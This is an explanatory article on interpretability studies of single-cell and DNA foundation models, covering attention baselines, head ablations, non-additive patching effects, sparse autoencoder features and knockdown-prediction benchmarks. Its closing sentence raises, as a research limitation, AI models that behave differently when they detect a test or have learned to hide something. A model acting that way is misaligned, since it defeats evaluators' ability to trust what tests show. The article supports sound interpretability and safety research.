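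A method can score lower than a baseline and still contain information the baseline lacks. Kendiukhov therefore added the attention scores to the three gene properties in a logistic regression that predicts whether a gene responds to a knockdown, using all 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and another gene. The AUROC changed by −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0. This tightly limits what the attention scores could add. About 56 genes respond to a typical knockdown, and moving just one of them from an average position to the top of the list would raise the AUROC by roughly 0.105 / 56, or 0.002. The result was the same with a nonlinear model and on genes left out of the fitting.

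One follow-up test is harder to reconcile with the other results. Kendiukhov matched each responding gene with five unresponsive genes that had similar activity, variability and detection rates. Attention alone still had an average AUROC of 0.609 per knockdown, but it again added nothing to the regression. If the matching had worked perfectly, the gene properties would not have helped predict which genes responded, and attention should have improved the regression. Perhaps attention scores are not comparable between knockdowns, so using a single weight for all of them loses information. Attention may therefore contain a little specific information that the main analysis couldn't use.

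In RPE1, a line of retinal cells, attention had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.66 for correlation. But the gene properties alone reached 0.942, and adding attention raised that by only 0.0001. A researcher who compared attention only with correlation would have missed this and reported a success.

Co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active together, explains little of attention's association with known gene regulation, although the paper's title suggests that attention reflects co-expression. In a late layer, attention identified known pairs of transcription factor and target gene with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for correlation, and 97% of the association remained after controlling for co-expression. In a separate analysis, controlling for the gene properties instead removed about 76% of the signal. Kendiukhov therefore restates the claim in the supplement to say that attention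 contains biological structure, including some about regulation, but is redundant with simple gene properties for predicting the effects of a knockdown.

### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulation, set the outputs of the best-matching heads to zero, and recalculated the AUROC for knockdowns, which had been 0.704.

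| Heads removed | Fall in AUROC, best-matching heads | Fall in AUROC, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing up to 50 of the best-matching heads made no significant difference, while removing 10 or 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads also did no significant harm (bottom row), which fits this conclusion poorly. The losses are also small, so they may depend mostly on which random heads were drawn.

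A null result from an ablation means little if the ablation hardly changed anything. To rule this out, Kendiukhov ran 2,000 cells through the model with and without an intervention and compared the hidden states h and h′ by their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (h·h′) / (|h| |h′|).

A distance of 0 means the direction of the hidden state is unchanged. The check covered three interventions that replaced heads' attention with equal weights for all genes and three that set the output of MLP layers to zero. The largest distance for each intervention ranged from 0.023 to 0.190, so all six changed the hidden state. Equalising the attention of 10 best-matching heads also changed the model's output 23 times as much as equalising that of 10 random heads. The check did not cover the zeroed heads in the table, but equalising attention gave similar results.

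This check also can't show whether an ablation could have affected the AUROC, which comes from attention weights, not from Geneformer's output. The starting AUROC of 0.704 is the same as the score for layer 13. If Kendiukhov read the attention from that layer, nothing computed later could affect the AUROC. Consistent with this, removing all the heads in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, changed it by exactly 0.0000, whereas removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. Heads that match known regulation are probably concentrated in late layers, where the match is strongest, while a random draw includes many early heads. The ablations may therefore have removed parts of the model that come after the point of measurement. Removing them would still change the final output, as the check found. A better check would confirm that the intervention can change the quantity being scored.

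### Patching effects that don't add up

Activation patching usually measures one component at a time, and researchers then rank the components by their effects. Kendiukhov used archived patching results from scGPT to test whether the individual effects add up to the total. If T is the total effect and mᵢ is the effect of component i alone, the leftover is

R = T − Σᵢ mᵢ.

Some of R is measurement noise, so the paper uses a cautious lower bound on its size:

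A = max(0, |R| − 1.96 × standard error of R).

Suppose the total effect is 1, the individual effects sum to 0.1, and the standard error is 0.09. Then R is 0.9 and A is about 0.72. The bound was positive in 10 of 16 comparisons across immune, kidney and lung cells, and the median ratio of A to the total effect was 0.725. If the effects were additive, noise would produce a positive bound in about one of 16 comparisons. However, the 16 comparisons come from only six runs, so they are not independent.

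A ratio of 0.725 does not mean that interactions cause 72.5% of the behaviour. Suppose removing two heads together has an effect of 1. If either head alone is enough for the behaviour, removing just one has no effect, so the individual effects sum to 0 and R is 1. If both heads are needed, removing either one has an effect of 1, so the individual effects sum to 2 and R is −1. The ratio is 1 in both cases, but a ranking by individual effects makes the first pair look unimportant and the second look twice as important as it is. Researchers should report the sign of R as well as its size.

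Kendiukhov also asked how many statements such as "head A matters more than head B" would still hold if interactions had biased the estimates. At one setting of the assumed bias, 6.7% of the comparisons were robust, and at three times that setting only 0.3% were. Single-component patching can't establish the other comparisons, though they may still be correct. In simulated data, Shapley values had a correlation of 0.79 with the true ranking, compared with 0.41 for single-component patching. The simulation used the paper's own assumptions, so this is weak evidence about real models.

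### Features that match pathways but not regulators

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Kendiukhov looked for regulatory knowledge outside attention by training a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models. This produced 82,525 active features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activate it most and checked whether they overlapped with a known group, such as the genes for cell division, more than expected by chance. Depending on the model and layer, 29% to 59% of the features received at least one label.

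Many of these labels make sense. For example, one feature in Geneformer's first layer responds to CDK1, CDC20 and other cell-cycle genes. But genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so a model that has learned only which genes occur together would also have such features. The labels show that the features are organised biologically, but not that the model represents what causes what.

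Kendiukhov also removed 50 well-labelled features from Geneformer one at a time. The median effect on the genes in a feature's label was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. The test itself produces some of this difference, because a feature's label comes from the genes where it is most active, and removing the feature changes those positions most. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, but Kendiukhov lacked the original activity levels and had to set them all to 1.

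In a harder test using knockdown data, Kendiukhov gave Geneformer the measured profiles of cells in which biologists had silenced one of 100 genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets. At least one feature changed significantly for 92 of the 100 genes. The features that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% the study had set as its threshold for success.

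A high figure such as 92% was to be expected, because the cells had already responded to the knockdown. This changed the model's input, so at least one feature was almost bound to change. The 6.2% comes from 48 factors, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. On average, only 2.54 features changed per knockdown, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets, and the database of targets is incomplete.

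To find out whether the autoencoder was at fault, Kendiukhov trained new ones on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from three human tissues. The rate rose to 5 of 48, or 10.4%, but the five matches included none of the three factors that had matched before. This looks more like chance than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer. But the control changed only the autoencoder's training data, so a different tool might still find regulatory knowledge that both versions missed.

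*Hidden State Genomics* (2026) reached a similar result with a DNA language model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on all 24 layers of Nucleotide Transformer v2, a 500-million-parameter model that learned by filling in hidden stretches of DNA. They first tried to label features by correlating them with known regulatory tracks, but the labels were inconsistent between layers and too weak to support causal claims. They then found and intervened on features that distinguish DNA that binds the cancer drug cisplatin from DNA that doesn't. Suppressive features could erase the signal that a separate classifier used to predict binding. Features associated with binding shifted the classifier's predictions cumulatively, depending on which other binding signals were present.

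The paper concludes that the features capture fine details of the sequence and its conservation better than complex regulatory logic. The task may have contributed to this result, since cisplatin mostly attaches to neighbouring G letters, which a model can recognise from local information alone.

### Simple rivals for predicting knockdowns

One test of whether these models contain any regulatory knowledge is how well they predict, because a model that accurately predicts the effect of silencing a gene must have learned something relevant, even if no tool can find it. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep networks with deliberately simple methods, and found that none of the seven networks did better.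 One of the simple methods predicts the average response for every knockdown, and another predicts the effect of changing two genes by adding their separate effects.

Later evidence mostly agrees, with some exceptions. *Systema*, a 2025 benchmark, found that averages over perturbed cells did about as well as scGPT and two other methods on ten datasets. But *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models*, which used 17 datasets and 24 measures of accuracy, reports that foundation models frequently outperform simpler methods. Models that captured a cell's overall profile well often did poorly on the specific effects of a perturbation, or the reverse, so which model ranks best can depend on the measure. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, treats the question as open for this reason.

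*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent comparison. In the predictors it studied, a foundation model encodes untreated cells, then a second network, the decoder, adds a learned code for the silenced gene and predicts the new activity levels. The study compared each predictor with a linear model that received the same inputs as the decoder. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured changes in four cell lines. "Far" knockdowns are those whose measured response resembled no response in the training data.

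| Foundation model | Decoder, all knockdowns | Linear model, all knockdowns | Decoder, far knockdowns | Linear model, far knockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |

Predicting the average training response every time gave 0.257 overall and 0.073 for far knockdowns. So in November 2026 a linear model could still match most of these predictors, although the one with Tahoe-x1 did better overall. All three did worse than their linear counterparts on far knockdowns, where a biologist would most need the help. The linear models partly depend on the decoder, because they use the codes it learned for each silenced gene. The test was also fairly easy, since the decoder had trained on data from the other three cell lines, including knockdowns of the same genes.

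Zhang and colleagues intervened on activations to find out why. For each knockdown, the decoder's first attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every cell. When they replaced the layer's output with its strongest direction, the accuracy of the predictors that use SE-600M and Tahoe-x1 changed by at most 0.003. The predictor that uses scGPT lost more accuracy and needed additional directions. Substituting a random direction removed most of the accuracy. Between 4 and 32 fixed directions, estimated from training data, were enough to preserve accuracy for all knockdowns. The predictors get a response wrong if it requires other directions.

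This explanation fits the laboratory data. In liver cells, the predictors did well on RPL6, a gene for part of the cell's protein-making machinery, because the training data included similar genes. They did poorly on SNAPC5, whose response is unlike any in training. Across all cell lines and predictors, accuracy fell steadily with distance from the nearest training response. Noise may explain some of this fall, because weak responses are mostly noise, which no model can predict and which resembles nothing in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the distance using the predicted response instead of the measured one. This tracked accuracy almost as well, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.81, so biologists can use it to decide which predictions to trust before running an experiment.

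A model that predicts effects well may be unable to infer their causes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested whether scGPT and two other predictors could identify the gene that biologists had silenced in a cell line left out of training. All three did little better than chance.

### Cells as a proving ground

Some interpretability researchers think models of the cell are a better place to test their tools than language models. Cell models are small enough to analyse exhaustively, and when a tool suggests that gene A regulates gene B, researchers can silence A and measure B. For example, the attention networks agreed fairly well with a database of known regulation, and in language-model research the investigation might have ended there. Only the knockdown experiments showed that the networks added almost no predictive value beyond a gene's variability.

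However, a knockdown tests the model and the tool together. If lucky matches are ignored,

share of true relationships found = share the model has learned × share of those the tool detects.

A result of 6% could mean that Geneformer has learned nearly everything and the autoencoder misses most of it, or that Geneformer has learned 6% and the autoencoder finds it all. Failures are therefore weak evidence about the tool unless there is separate evidence that the model had something to find. A success is easier to interpret, because a tool that extracts correct relationships that simple baselines can't supply must have found them in the model.

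For several of these models that evidence is missing. Single-cell models predict the effects of knockdowns poorly, which suggests that they have learned little about specific regulation. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) tested DNA language models, including Nucleotide Transformer, in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*. They trained networks to predict regulatory measurements from the models' internal representations, which were generally no more useful than one-hot encoded DNA. In a test on transcription factor binding, Nucleotide Transformer's summary of a sequence did about as well as the frequencies of the sequence's two-letter combinations, except for the factor CTCF. A tool that finds only local sequence patterns in such a model may therefore be describing it correctly.

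One remedy is to choose models that are known to have learned what the tool is meant to find. Bjerregaard and colleagues could predict the effects of mutations on splicing from AlphaGenome's activations, even in new genes, so a tool that found nothing about splicing in those activations would have missed something. Another remedy is to simulate the cells. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes training a predictor built on scGPT with data from an artificial network of 128 genes, where every regulatory link is known, and comparing it with versions that have random weights. Such data could supply the positive control that Kendiukhov acknowledges is missing from the attention study, which never showed that its tests could detect real regulation in realistic data.

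The biological data used as ground truth are also less reliable than the argument implies. In one of Kendiukhov's tests on brain cells, attention had an AUROC of 0.524 against a database of known regulation, and two established algorithms for inferring gene networks had 0.523 and 0.526. When every method scores close to chance, a benchmark can't show which is best. In another test, only 51 of 3.7 million possible gene pairs were listed as regulatory. Giving scGPT more cells made its network worse by a measure based on the strongest links but better by AUROC. Knockdowns have a different limitation, because silencing a gene also changes genes that it regulates only indirectly.

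A solid result from a model of the cell may not carry over to language models. Nobody has shown that patching effects in a large language model are as far from additive as those in scGPT. Backup heads make some non-additivity likely, but its size could be very different. To measure it, a researcher who has already patched each component separately needs only one more run that patches them all together.

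The training data also differ. Text has a natural order, but a cell's genes have none until Geneformer sorts them by activity. Most single-cell data are snapshots of undisturbed cells and contain few clues about what causes what. Text includes many explanations and reports of experiments, so a language model could learn causal relationships that a cell model has no opportunity to learn. A tool that finds only correlations in Geneformer might therefore find causal knowledge in a language model.

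Safety researchers also need to know whether their tools work on a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, or that has learned to hide something. Geneformer cannot distinguish an experiment from ordinary use, so results from cell models cannot show whether they do.
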